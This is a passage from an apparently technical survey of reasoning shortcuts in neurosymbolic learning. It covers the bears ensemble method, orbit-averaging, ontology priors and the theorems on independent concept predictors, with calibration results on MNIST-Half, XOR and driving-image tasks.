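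On MNIST-Half, by contrast, Marconato and colleagues report five runs for each of three architectures, and apparently none of the 15 found the intended reading. If each training pair occurs in both orders, the seven ordered pairs contain 14 digits, 6 of which are 0s and 1s. Every consistent map reads those 6 correctly, and both shortcuts get all the others wrong, so a network with either shortcut has a concept accuracy of 6/14, or 43%. Each architecture's average accuracy was almost exactly that, with a spread of about one percentage point. If the three consistent maps were equally likely and the runs were independent, all 15 runs would miss the intended reading about 0.2% of the time.

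Training many ordinary networks and averaging them would thus give the intended reading almost no weight in this task. Requiring every map to have some prior probability does not prevent this, since a tiny probability meets the requirement.

Approximate methods can miss some of the possible meanings. The Laplace approximation, for example, places a Gaussian around the parameters of one trained network, so it mostly covers networks that give the concepts the same meanings. Exploring many parameter settings does not guarantee a variety of meanings either, because different settings can produce the same concept predictions. Marconato and colleagues therefore make their networks differ in the concepts they predict.

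### An argument from symmetry

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, defend the even split on other grounds. They describe assignments that the rules do not distinguish using homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which a collection also records the ways its members count as the same. They note, however, that their finite results need only elementary group theory.

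Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf consider the reversible relabelings of the assignments that leave every label unchanged. Doing one such relabeling after another gives another, so together they form a *group*. The *orbit* of an assignment is the set of assignments that the group can turn it into, and Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf identify the orbit with the confusion set. If nothing in the task distinguishes the members of an orbit, a relabeling should not change the model's probabilities. Some relabeling turns any member into any other, so only an even split meets this condition. They checked this step with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

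By the same argument, equal weights and highest entropy agree when the consistent maps form a group. The same number of maps then leads to each member of the confusion set, so giving each map equal weight splits the probability evenly over the set. In the driving table, the identity and the two maps that merge the concepts do not form a group, because a merge has no inverse.

From this result they derive a simple correction called *orbit-averaging*. A designer trains one ordinary network with concept distribution p(c | x) and replaces it with

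p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹·c | x), summed over every relabeling g in the group G,

where |G| is the number of relabelings. The correction only moves probability between assignments with the same label, so the label predictions do not change, and it requires no further training.

One test of orbit-averaging used single images of the digits 0 to 5, with one label for 0, a second for 1 and 2, and a third for 3, 4 and 5. Over 20 networks, the correction reduced the calibration error on the five ambiguous digits from 0.588 to 0.013, while label accuracy stayed at 99.6%. The best bears ensemble that kept its label accuracy had an error of 0.102, and a network trained toward the even split had an error of 0.054. Orbit-averaging had an advantage in these comparisons because the designer gave it the correct group. The error measure also counts a tie between k digits as 1/k correct, so an even split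 over a set that contains the true digit does well almost by construction.

Calibration error can be low even when the group is too large. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf deliberately used such a group, mixing the digit 0 with 1 and 2, the calibration error on the ambiguous digits fell to 0.009, slightly better than with the correct group. But label accuracy dropped to 83.5%, and accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 99.7% to 37.3%. A group that was too small left some digits uncorrected but did not cause this loss of accuracy. Label accuracy can therefore reveal an oversized group without any concept labels.

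The more serious limit is that a shortcut need not be a reversible relabeling. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half use one value for two different digits, so the group of digit relabelings contains only the identity. Orbit-averaging would therefore not change the confidence of a network with shortcut A. Applying the relabelings to whole pairs does not solve this, because swapping the two digits never changes a sum. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) would then have equal probability, which brings back the needless doubt about 0 and 1.

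Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge another case where the even split is wrong. If the data carry weak evidence for one reading over another, the correct probabilities are slightly unequal. Their correction removes that difference, and they suggest an ensemble or a more flexible model for such tasks.

### Using knowledge to favor some readings

A designer often knows things about the concepts that the task's rules leave out, such as that a traffic light is rarely red and green at once. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use such statements to give some readings more weight than others. An *ontology* is a set of statements about how concepts relate, and each statement, or *axiom*, in their method has a cost that an assignment pays for violating it. An assignment with total cost E(c) has its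 probability multiplied by exp(−βE(c)), where β sets the strength of the prior. The score of a consistent map then depends on V(α), the average cost of the readings that the map produces on the data:

score(α) = exp(−β V(α)).

For example, suppose that the smaller digit always comes first in MNIST-Half. Let the penalty be 4 for an assignment whose first digit is larger than its second, let β be 1, and let the four training pairs be equally frequent. The intended reading never violates the axiom. Shortcut A reads (2, 3) as (3, 2), so it violates the axiom on one pair in four and has an average penalty of 1. Shortcut B reads (2, 3) as (4, 1) and (2, 4) as (4, 2), so its average penalty is 2. The scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which normalize to weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model remains uncertain about the digits, but it favors the intended reading for a reason that the designer can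 state.

Song and Hoehndorf tested an ordering prior of this kind on sums of two digits from 0 to 9, always with the smaller digit first. Over ten runs, their network had a concept F1 of 0.498, compared with 0.267 for the best other method that used no concept labels. When they also used the prior and the rules to choose the most likely digits for each predicted sum, the F1 rose to 0.915. Without the ordering axiom, the network's own score fell to 0.260, so the gain came from the order of the digits, which the sum does not contain.

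The prior improved the concepts, but its confidence was less well calibrated than that of a bears ensemble of three networks. In that experiment, the calibration error was 0.176 with the prior and 0.112 with the ensemble. On a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, the prior reached a concept F1 of 0.362, compared with 0.330 for the best other method without concept labels, but its calibration error was 0.351, compared with 0.184 for the ensemble.

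This may be because the prior cancels out once a network is certain of a single assignment with the right label. At that point, the prior multiplies the numerator and denominator of the label probability by the same factor. The prior can therefore steer a network toward one map early in training, but it does not make the network spread probability over several maps. To get the 67%, 24% and 9% in the example, a designer would have to combine the prior with an ensemble or another model that can represent a mixture.

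Song and Hoehndorf also compare these soft penalties with strict rules that forbid violations. If errors in the axioms change the penalty of any assignment by at most ε, its log prior probability changes by at most 2βε. With strict rules, a single wrong axiom can exclude an assignment that really occurs, and the network then receives no training signal toward it. When they deleted random axioms from a soft prior, the concept scores fell gradually. When they added an axiom that favored a particular shortcut, the predictions moved toward that shortcut as the penalty increased, so the quality of unequal weights depends on the knowledge used to set them.

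Checking this knowledge can require the concept labels that the method aims to avoid. For the driving data, Song and Hoehndorf accepted an axiom only if fewer than 5% of the real concept labels violated it. On the full set of 21 BDD-OIA concepts, no axiom passed the same kind of check, so they used no prior there.

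## Training an ensemble to disagree about concepts

Ordinary training produces a network that maps inputs to concepts in one way, with high confidence, and several networks trained this way often learn the same shortcut. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues published a method that encourages each new network to map inputs to concepts differently from the earlier ones, then averages the networks to approximate a mixture of consistent maps. The method, called *bears* ("BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts"), needs no concept labels and works with different kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor.

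### The algorithm

bears trains its networks, called *members*, one after another:

1. Train the first member on the labels in the usual way.
2. Train a second member from a new random starting point. Reward it for correct labels and also for concept predictions that differ from those of the first member.
3. Add further members in the same way, comparing each one with all the members so far. The earlier members stay fixed while a new one trains.
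4. To make a prediction, average the members' concept distributions with equal weights.

Averaged over the training examples, member number t maximizes

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄(c | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x)).

The first term is the label log-likelihood, which ordinary training also maximizes. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new member's concept distribution is from p̄, the average concept distribution of members 1 to t, including the new member. The third term is the new member's concept entropy. The designer sets the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

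The two extra terms come from the fact that the entropy of an average of several distributions equals their average KL divergence from that average plus their average entropy. Suppose two members are given a 2 next to a 3. If one puts all its probability on (2, 3) and the other on (3, 2), their average has entropy log 2, all from the KL part. If each member splits its probability evenly between the two pairs, the entropy is again log 2, but all of it comes from the members' own entropy. Since the aim is high entropy in the average, each new member is trained to maximize its own contribution to this sum.

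The formula above has the correct signs for implementing the method. The pseudocode in the paper by Marconato and colleagues adds the KL and entropy terms to a loss that training minimizes, which would reward members for agreeing. Another formula in the appendix has a similar error in the label term. Their conference slides have the right signs, but p̄ covers only the earlier members there, which changes how the KL term behaves.

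### What the disagreement term rewards

The KL divergence is zero if the new member's predictions equal the average, and it is never negative. Because the new member is part of the average, the divergence also has an upper limit. The average gives each assignment at least 1/t of the probability that the new member gives it, so the ratio p_t(c) / p̄(c) is at most t, and

0 ≤ KL(p_t ‖ p̄) ≤ log t.

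If p̄ included only the earlier members, a new member's reward could be unlimited when it predicted something to which they all assigned zero probability, and the labels could lose their influence on training.

With two members, the divergence is at most log 2, about 0.69. Suppose the first member is certain that a picture shows (2, 3). If the second member agrees, the average is the same as its own prediction, and the divergence is 0. If the second member is certain of (3, 2), the average gives each pair 1/2, and the divergence is log (1 / ½) = log 2. If the second member gives (3, 2) 90%, the divergence is 0.45, and if it gives each pair 50%, the divergence is only 0.14, about a fifth of the maximum. The term therefore favors confident predictions of a different pair over predictions that split the probability between both pairs.

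MNIST-Half has three consistent maps, and each assigns different concepts to the pair (2, 3). Suppose each ensemble member follows exactly one of these maps and the first member follows shortcut A. The table shows the divergence that each later member would get on images of this pair.

| New member | Maps of the earlier members | Reward for the least used map | Reward for the most used map |
|---|---|---|---|
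| 2 | A | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 4 | A, B, intended | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | A, A, B, intended | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Ideally, five members would split 2, 2 and 1 across the three maps. Their average would then have a concept entropy of 1.05 on this pair, close to the maximum of 1.10.

The pair (0, 1) has only one consistent reading, so a member can disagree about it only by giving some probability to a wrong sum. Whether this improves the training objective depends on γ₁. Marconato and colleagues' implementation divides the KL term by log t and the entropy by its largest possible value, so that both terms lie between 0 and 1. Suppose four members read (0, 1) correctly and with certainty, and the fifth moves a small probability δ to a pair with another sum. Its label log-likelihood falls by about δ, and its scaled divergence rises by about 0.5δ. The paper used γ₁ = 0.8 for DeepProbLog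 on this task, so the divergence term adds only about 0.4δ and the member does better by staying correct. If γ₁ were above about 2, the member would do better by being slightly wrong.

The KL term rewards members for reading each image differently, but it does not ensure that every map has a member. In the simplified driving task, the network must predict whether a stop is for a pedestrian or a red light, and an extra rule excludes swapping the two, which leaves three maps. If the first member labels everything a red light, the second gets the highest reward by labeling everything a pedestrian, because the two then disagree in every scene. A third member gets the same reward, 0.41, from any of the three maps, so the ensemble may consist entirely of shortcuts. Its disagreement would still show users that pedestrians and red lights are easy to confuse, but the right answer would get only the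 weight that the shortcuts give it.

### Averaging pairs instead of digits

A typical member predicts each digit separately and multiplies the probabilities to get the probability of a pair. The ensemble has to average these pair probabilities, not the digit probabilities. If one member is certain of (2, 3) and another of (3, 2), averaging over pairs gives each pair probability 1/2, and the sum 5 still has probability 1. Averaging over digits would make each digit equally likely to be 2 or 3. Multiplying would then give (2, 2) and (3, 3) probability 1/4 each, and the probability of the sum 5 would fall to 1/2.

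Averaging the members can therefore make the digits dependent, even though each member treats them as independent. This is how bears avoids the limit that van Krieken and colleagues proved for single networks that assume independence.

### Why general methods for uncertainty fall short

Machine learning already has several standard methods for making networks less overconfident, and Marconato and colleagues compared bears with four of them.

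*Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random neurons in a single trained network and averages the predictions of the resulting versions, 30 in these experiments. If that network has shortcut A, most of the versions will also read a 2 as a 3.

The *Laplace approximation* has a similar problem, because it samples weights close to those of one trained network. Marconato and colleagues applied it to the layer that outputs the concepts, again with 30 samples. To move from shortcut A to shortcut B, the network would have to change its output for three of the five digits.

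A *probabilistic concept bottleneck model* outputs a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single score. The network can therefore represent uncertainty about a concept, but training on labels does not make it uncertain about a shortcut that always leads to the right label.

*Deep ensembles* are the method most similar to bears. They train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs. The networks can learn different maps, but they can also all learn the same one. The version in the comparison also had a term that rewarded diversity, but that term did not depend on the knowledge.

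### Results on MNIST-Half

Marconato and colleagues tested each method on DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, running each combination five times. Training used 2,940 digit pairs. The test data had 420 pairs with the four kinds of sum seen in training and 1,080 pairs with other sums. The deep ensembles and bears each had five members.

The main measure was the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

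ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|, summed over the bins B,

where |B| is the number of predictions in a bin and n is the total number. If a model is 90% confident about 100 digits and gets 40 of them right, those digits have a gap of 0.5. The table shows the concept ECE, with the training sums before the slash and the unseen sums after it.

| Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
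|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.73 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
| bears | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.32 |

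bears roughly halved the error on the training sums in all three architectures, and no other method came close. The deep ensembles varied a lot between runs in some cases. For DeepProbLog on unseen sums, their ECE had a standard deviation of 0.13, perhaps because in some runs the members happened to find different shortcuts without any push.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) repeated part of this comparison with ten runs and got nearly the same results. On the training sums, bears reduced the concept ECE from 0.69 to 0.37 for DeepProbLog and from 0.71 to 0.38 for the Semantic Loss.

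The absolute ECE values need some caution. A network that is certain of every digit and gets 43% of them right has an ECE of 0.57, but the paper reports an ECE of 0.69 with an accuracy of 0.43. It probably computed the two numbers in different ways. Comparisons between methods are less affected, as long as every row in the table used the same calculation.

bears did not make the concepts more accurate. Concept accuracy on the training sums stayed at about 0.43 in every combination, which is what a network with either shortcut achieves. If the five members had spread evenly over the three maps, the intended reading should have come out on top in some runs, and the accuracy would have varied. The ensembles therefore probably gave most of their weight to the two shortcuts. They knew less about which digit was which than a correct network does, but their confidence no longer hid this.

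With bears, label accuracy stayed at 98% or 99% on the training sums and at 8% or less on the unseen ones, so the ensemble still gets most new sums wrong, but its confidence in those answers is better calibrated. On unseen sums, bears reduced the label ECE from 0.92 to 0.39 for DeepProbLog and from 0.94 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only from 0.95 to 0.75 for the Semantic Loss. The Semantic Loss network predicted the label with a separate classifier that did not apply the addition rule to the predicted digits, so ensemble members could disagree about the digits and still agree on a wrong sum.

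A low ECE does not by itself show awareness, because a method can lower the ECE by making the model uncertain about everything. Marconato and colleagues also plotted an entropy for each digit value. For 0, for example, they computed the entropy of the yes-or-no answer to "is this a 0?" for each image and averaged over the images. With bears, the entropy was low for 0 and high for the other values. The Laplace approximation, which was second best on average, had trouble keeping the entropy for 0 low, especially with the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Some of its gain in the table therefore came from uncertainty about 0, which the data determine.

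### Results on MNIST-Even-Odd

This task is harder than MNIST-Half. It has 49 shortcuts, and they affect every digit. The table shows results on the kinds of sum seen in training, before and after adding a five-member bears ensemble.

| Architecture | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE | Label ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.71 → 0.93 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.81 → 0.25 | 0.11 → 0.21 |
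| Semantic Loss | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.82 → 0.34 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 → 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.64 → 0.11 | 0.29 → 0.11 |

The rise in label accuracy is surprising, because the extra loss terms compete with the label loss during training. A plain deep ensemble raised DeepProbLog's accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.76, so averaging alone does not explain the rise. A single DeepProbLog network seems to get stuck in a solution that gets some sums wrong. Pushing later members away from that solution may have helped them find better ones.

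Concept ECE is a weaker test of awareness here than on MNIST-Half. Every digit is ambiguous in this task, so a model that was uncertain about every digit would also have a low concept ECE. Label accuracy separates awareness from general uncertainty, and bears did well on it. Ordinary deep ensembles were more useful than on MNIST-Half in one case, where they halved the concept ECE of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.64 to 0.32. With 49 possible shortcuts, networks from different starting points may be more likely to learn different ones.

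### Results on driving images

The labels in BDD-OIA cover four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog on this dataset, because it alone among the three architectures guarantees that predictions obey the traffic rules. They used 20 ensemble members because this task has many more shortcuts. The table shows the concept ECE, averaged over the 21 concepts, and the F1 scores for labels and concepts.

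| Method | Concept ECE | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| bears | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

bears had the lowest concept ECE at a small cost in label quality, and its concepts improved as much as those of the probabilistic concept bottleneck. But an average gap of 0.58 is still large.

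The paper also gives much better figures for three groups of concepts. The ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts behind moving forward and stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 for those behind right turns, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for those behind left turns. These cannot be averages of the same per-concept values, because averaging the group figures over all 21 concepts gives about 0.09, not 0.58. They probably come from pooling all the predictions in a group before sorting them into bins, which lets errors cancel. Suppose a model gives "pedestrian" and "red light" 50% in every image, and every image contains a pedestrian but no red light. Each concept alone has a gap of 0.5 between confidence and accuracy, but the pooled predictions are right half the time at 50% confidence, so their gap is zero. The average over single concepts is the better guide for a user deciding whether to trust a particular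 concept.

On the two digit tasks, Marconato and colleagues set the entropy term's weight, γ₂, to 0 because the term made almost no difference. On BDD-OIA, the KL term alone did not find enough different shortcuts, so they used γ₁ = 0.1 for the KL term and γ₂ = 1. This gave the reward for being unsure ten times the weight of the reward for disagreeing. The published results do not show how much of the improvement came from each.

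*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports ten runs on the same dataset, with lower values throughout but the same pattern. In these runs, bears reduced DeepProbLog's concept ECE from 0.39 to 0.16 and raised its concept F1 from 10.4 to 19.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its label F1 fell from 63.7 to 60.8. Label quality fell by two or three points in both papers.

### What bears costs

Training time grows with the number of members, and each new member is slower to train than an ordinary network because its objective needs the concept predictions of all the earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues found that each training batch for the last of five members on MNIST-Half took 6.6 to 8.5 times as long as for the same network without bears. A member of a deep ensemble took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long per batch as an ordinary network. For DeepProbLog, a full bears ensemble of five would take at most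 about 28 times as long to train as one network, and less if the earlier members were faster. Since the earlier members no longer change, a designer could store their predictions instead of recomputing them.

The compute needed to train the ensemble depends heavily on how much of the network the members share. On BDD-OIA, a pretrained object detector turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, and each member was a small network with one hidden layer that took those numbers as input. Training 20 such members is practical, but training 20 large image models from scratch might not be.

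In theory, an ensemble may need as many members as there are consistent maps, which is impossible for BDD-OIA. In practice far fewer are enough, since two members that disagree already show that a concept is open. Marconato and colleagues put the number at 5 to 10 in a survey. A small ensemble can still miss an open concept if all its members agree on it, and disagreement among t members can add at most log t to the entropy, however many readings the confusion set contains.

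The size of an ensemble also makes fair comparisons difficult. Song and Hoehndorf compared their ontology prior with a bears ensemble of three members, which has three times as many parameters as the other methods. They therefore also ran bears with one member. But a single member's divergence from its own average is always zero, so this version amounts to an ordinary network, perhaps with an entropy term.

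bears can also make the labels less well calibrated. On the MNIST-Half training sums, the label ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09 for DeepProbLog and from 0.02 to 0.06 for Logic Tensor Networks. It stayed at 0.01 for the Semantic Loss, with its separate label classifier. Since the DeepProbLog ensemble got 99% of these sums right, its gap probably means that it was only about 90% confident in them. The likely cause is the disagreement term, which can lead members to put some probability on pairs with the wrong sum. This is mild underconfidence, and on BDD-OIA the label ECE improved slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06.

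Choosing γ₁ and γ₂ is probably the biggest practical difficulty. Marconato and colleagues found that if these weights are too small compared with the label loss, all members tend to converge on one shortcut, and the ensemble adds little. If they are too large, the members differ but may predict the labels badly. On MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, the best γ₁ was 0.1 for Logic Tensor Networks, 0.8 for DeepProbLog and 5 for the Semantic Loss. Logic Tensor Networks were unstable whatever the weights and needed an additional entropy penalty to converge.

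A designer can tune the weights without labels for concepts such as digits or traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues tried values between 0.1 and 10 and chose those that gave a low classification loss and high diversity on validation data. But diversity also rises when ensemble members put probability on wrong answers, so a designer has to check both measures.

### Later comparisons

Newer methods reach similar or better calibration without training an ensemble. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe two other ways to get an even split over the confusion set. One is to train a network directly toward that split, and the other is to use a network that can represent dependent concepts. NeSyDM, the model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, is a single network that represents dependent concepts. Its concept ECE on MNIST-Half was 0.05, against 0.37 for bears, but bears was slightly better calibrated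 on BDD-OIA, at 0.16 against 0.19.

bears may have an advantage in accuracy on some tasks. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Moose*, trained concept extractors with rules from formal ontologies, on handwritten digits and on synthetic images of pizzas, and added either bears or NeSyDM. bears more often gave the right concept the highest probability, and NeSyDM was better calibrated. A designer who needs one best guess for each concept may therefore prefer the ensemble, and one who mainly needs a reliable warning may prefer the single model.

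## Why a network that predicts concepts independently cannot do this

A bears ensemble needs several networks because a single network of the usual design cannot divide its probability among conflicting readings and still get the labels right. The obstacle is the *independence assumption*. The network predicts each concept separately from the input, and the predictor multiplies these predictions to get the probability of a whole assignment:

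p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x).

The independence assumption applies to one input at a time. If pedestrians and red lights often appear together at busy crossings, an independent network can still give both a high probability in the same images. But it cannot represent the belief that a particular image shows either a pedestrian or a red light and not both.

### Why most systems make the assumption

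Predicting concepts independently makes the network much smaller. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA, an independent network outputs 21 probabilities, while a network with a separate output for every assignment would need about 2.1 million.

Assuming independence also means that evaluating the label formula takes less computation. For the rule "stop if at least one of 21 hazards is present", the probability of "stop" is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₁), where pᵢ is the probability of hazard i. Without independence, the predictor has to add up the probabilities of more than two million assignments.

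Few rules simplify this neatly, so many systems compile their rules in advance into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the circuits can grow exponentially. If every concept has probability 1/2, evaluating the label formula amounts to counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is very hard in general.

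Mashkova and colleagues write that almost all predictors that compile their rules assume independence. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) lists DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss, NeurASP and Scallop among the systems that do this.

### Two calculations

In the XOR task, a shortcut-aware model splits its probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0) when the digits differ. An independent network that also gives each digit equal probability of being 0 or 1 assigns 1/4 to each of the four pairs, so the correct label gets a probability of only 1/2.

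No other setting works either. Let a be the probability that the left digit is a 1, and b the probability that the right digit is a 1. The probability that they differ is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

This is a weighted average of 1 − b and b, which cannot both be 1, so it reaches 1 only if a is 1 and b is 0, or the other way around. An independent network that is certain of the label must therefore be certain of both digits. If it has 10% doubt about each digit, the correct label gets a probability of 0.82.

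In MNIST-Half, the consistent maps send the pair (2, 3) to (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). An even mixture of the three always gives the sum 5. Its left digit is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and its right digit 1, 2 or 3. An independent network with those per-digit probabilities gives 1/9 to each of nine pairs, and only three of them add up to 5.

| Sum | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
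| Even mixture of the three maps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the per-digit probabilities | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

The sum 5 is still the most likely, so a predictor that reports its top choice would get this label right. But it would give 5 a probability of only 33%, even though the training data determine the answer, and training on label likelihood would push the network away from this state. In any addition task, changing one digit changes the sum, so an independent network can be certain of a sum only if it is certain of every digit.

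Discarding the assignments with the wrong label and rescaling the rest does not solve the problem. In the XOR task, dropping (0, 0) and (1, 1) from an even split over the four pairs does leave exactly the aware distribution. But Van Krieken and colleagues rejected this argument in 2024 because training does not stop at the even split. It drives the network toward certainty about one pair, where rescaling changes nothing. A predictor also can't discard pairs by label on a new input, since it doesn't yet know the label.

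### The two theorems

In their 2025 paper on shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues proved that this limit applies to nearly all tasks with shortcuts. They define awareness for a whole class of models, by asking what a model of that design could represent with the best possible parameters. The definitions start from a list of consistent maps:

- A class is *weakly aware* if it can represent at least one mixture in which every map on the list has some weight.
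- A class is *completely aware* if it can represent every mixture of the maps, whatever their weights.

Weak awareness requires very little, since a mixture with 99% on one map and 1% on the other would be enough for the XOR task. The theorems cover networks that can compute any function from the input to the separate concept probabilities, so a larger network would have the same limitation.

The proof uses the fact that a product of positive numbers is positive. Suppose that, for one image, an independent network gives positive probability to the values 2, 3 and 4 for the left digit and to 1, 2 and 3 for the right. It then gives positive probability to all nine combinations, because it multiplies the two digits' probabilities. In general, an independent network gives positive probability to every combination of the values that have positive probability for each concept.

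A mixture that gives weight to every map puts probability on all members of the confusion set and on nothing else. An independent network can represent this mixture only if the confusion set is a complete grid. With yes-or-no concepts, some concepts then have a fixed value and the others can take either value in any combination. Since every member of a confusion set has the same label, the fixed concepts must determine the label by themselves. Logicians call a partial assignment that does this an *implicant*. By the weak-awareness theorem, independent networks can be weakly aware only if every confusion set consists of all the ways to complete some implicant.

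| Task and true assignment | Confusion set | Smallest grid that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 4 pairs |
| MNIST-Half, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 pair |
| MNIST-Half, (2, 3) | (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) | 9 pairs |
| Driving, pedestrian only | pedestrian only, red light only, both | 4 combinations |

Only the pair (0, 1) in MNIST-Half passes the test, and its meaning is already unambiguous. In the other rows, the grid contains assignments that give the wrong label, such as an empty road in the driving task.

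Under the stricter complete-awareness theorem, independent networks are completely aware if and only if every confusion set has either one member or two members that differ in exactly one concept. Suppose two concepts are free, so that all four combinations are in the confusion set. An independent network can represent an even split over the four, but it can't put half the weight on "both true" and half on "both false", because the two concepts would then depend on each other.

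Van Krieken and colleagues give one example in which independence does no harm, where there are two concepts and the label equals the first. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian", and the network must also predict a concept "umbrella" that the rule never uses. The label then determines the meaning of "pedestrian" but gives no information about "umbrella". An independent network can be certain about the pedestrian and give the umbrella any probability, so it can represent every mixture of the map that identifies umbrellas correctly and the map that reverses them. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such programs meaningless in practice, since they amount to labeling some concepts directly and ignoring the rest.

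Partial annotation can produce the same structure in a more realistic task. Suppose someone annotates pedestrians, but not red lights, in every driving image. If there is no pedestrian, the label shows whether there is a red light. If there is a pedestrian, the car stops whether or not there is a red light, so the confusion set contains "pedestrian only" and "pedestrian and red light", which differ in one concept. By the complete-awareness theorem, an independent network could represent all the remaining uncertainty, so the independence assumption does less harm once a designer has annotated the right concept.

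### What training does in the XOR task

The theorems describe what a network can represent. When van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 networks that predict concepts independently, each became certain of one reading of the digits, and 11 learned the swap.

Training toward an even split over the pairs that fit each label left label accuracy at 51%, and the loss shows why. Apart from a constant, the loss for two different digits is

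−½ log [a(1 − b)] − ½ log [(1 − a)b],

and the loss for two equal digits is

−½ log [ab] − ½ log [(1 − a)(1 − b)].

Both expressions equal −½ log [a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]. The loss is therefore the same for every label and lowest when a and b are both 1/2, so the network learned nothing from the labels. The same objective worked for a network that can represent dependent concepts.

Rewarding entropy causes a related problem. In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues tested this on the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, using two adjustable probabilities and no images. With a weight of 0.1 on the entropy reward, every run ended up giving the forbidden combination a probability of 2.3%. An independent model cannot spread its probability evenly over "red", "green" and "neither" without also giving some to the forbidden combination, so rewarding a more even split led it to break the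 rule.

### An objection from a task without shortcuts

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) disputes the 2024 argument by van Krieken and colleagues, who used the traffic-light rule to claim that independence biases a model toward certainty about one option when several are valid. It attributes the bias to an incomplete loss function. The original Semantic Loss uses both examples that satisfy the rule and examples that break it, while the 2024 analysis used only examples that satisfy it.

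Faronius and Dos Martires tested this on the Traffic Lights MNIST task. Each input has one digit image for the red light and one for the green, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The label is true if at most one light is on. They trained two separate networks, one per light, on 3,200 examples, including extra cases with both lights on. Over 20 runs, the networks gave a high probability to the correct combination in all four cases.

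When the loss ignored the examples that break the rule, the bias appeared, and the networks predicted that both lights were off whatever the images showed. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations also did badly, even with the complete loss. It put most of its probability on the same one of the three permitted combinations for every input that satisfied the rule. Each training step raises a permitted combination's score in proportion to its current probability, so a small random lead keeps growing.

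In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues answered that Traffic Lights MNIST has no reasoning shortcuts for independent models, so it cannot show how these models behave when shortcuts exist. The reasoning takes two steps:

1. Only one combination breaks the rule, namely both lights on. To get this label right, each network must read an image of a 1 as "on".
2. If one image shows a 1 and the other a 0, the label is "at most one light on". The network that is given the 1 reads it as "on", so the other network must read the 0 as "off".

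Only the correct reading remains. Van Krieken and colleagues repeated the experiment and compared it with the XOR task, training an independent network on labels in both.

| Task | Shortcuts | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Lights MNIST | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.2 points |
| XOR | 1 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 55.0 points |

The missing examples in the 2024 analysis matter for the same reason. Without the cases where both lights are on, the labels no longer determine what a 1 means. Two separate networks then have eight consistent maps instead of one, and seven of them are shortcuts. The networks of Faronius and Dos Martires became certain of one of these shortcuts, which reads every light as off.

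Missing examples cannot explain the XOR result, because the training data included both labels and all four pairs of digits. But Faronius and Dos Martires are right that independence is not the only cause of overconfidence. Their network with four outputs could have represented any mixture of combinations, yet it settled on one.

### Models and languages

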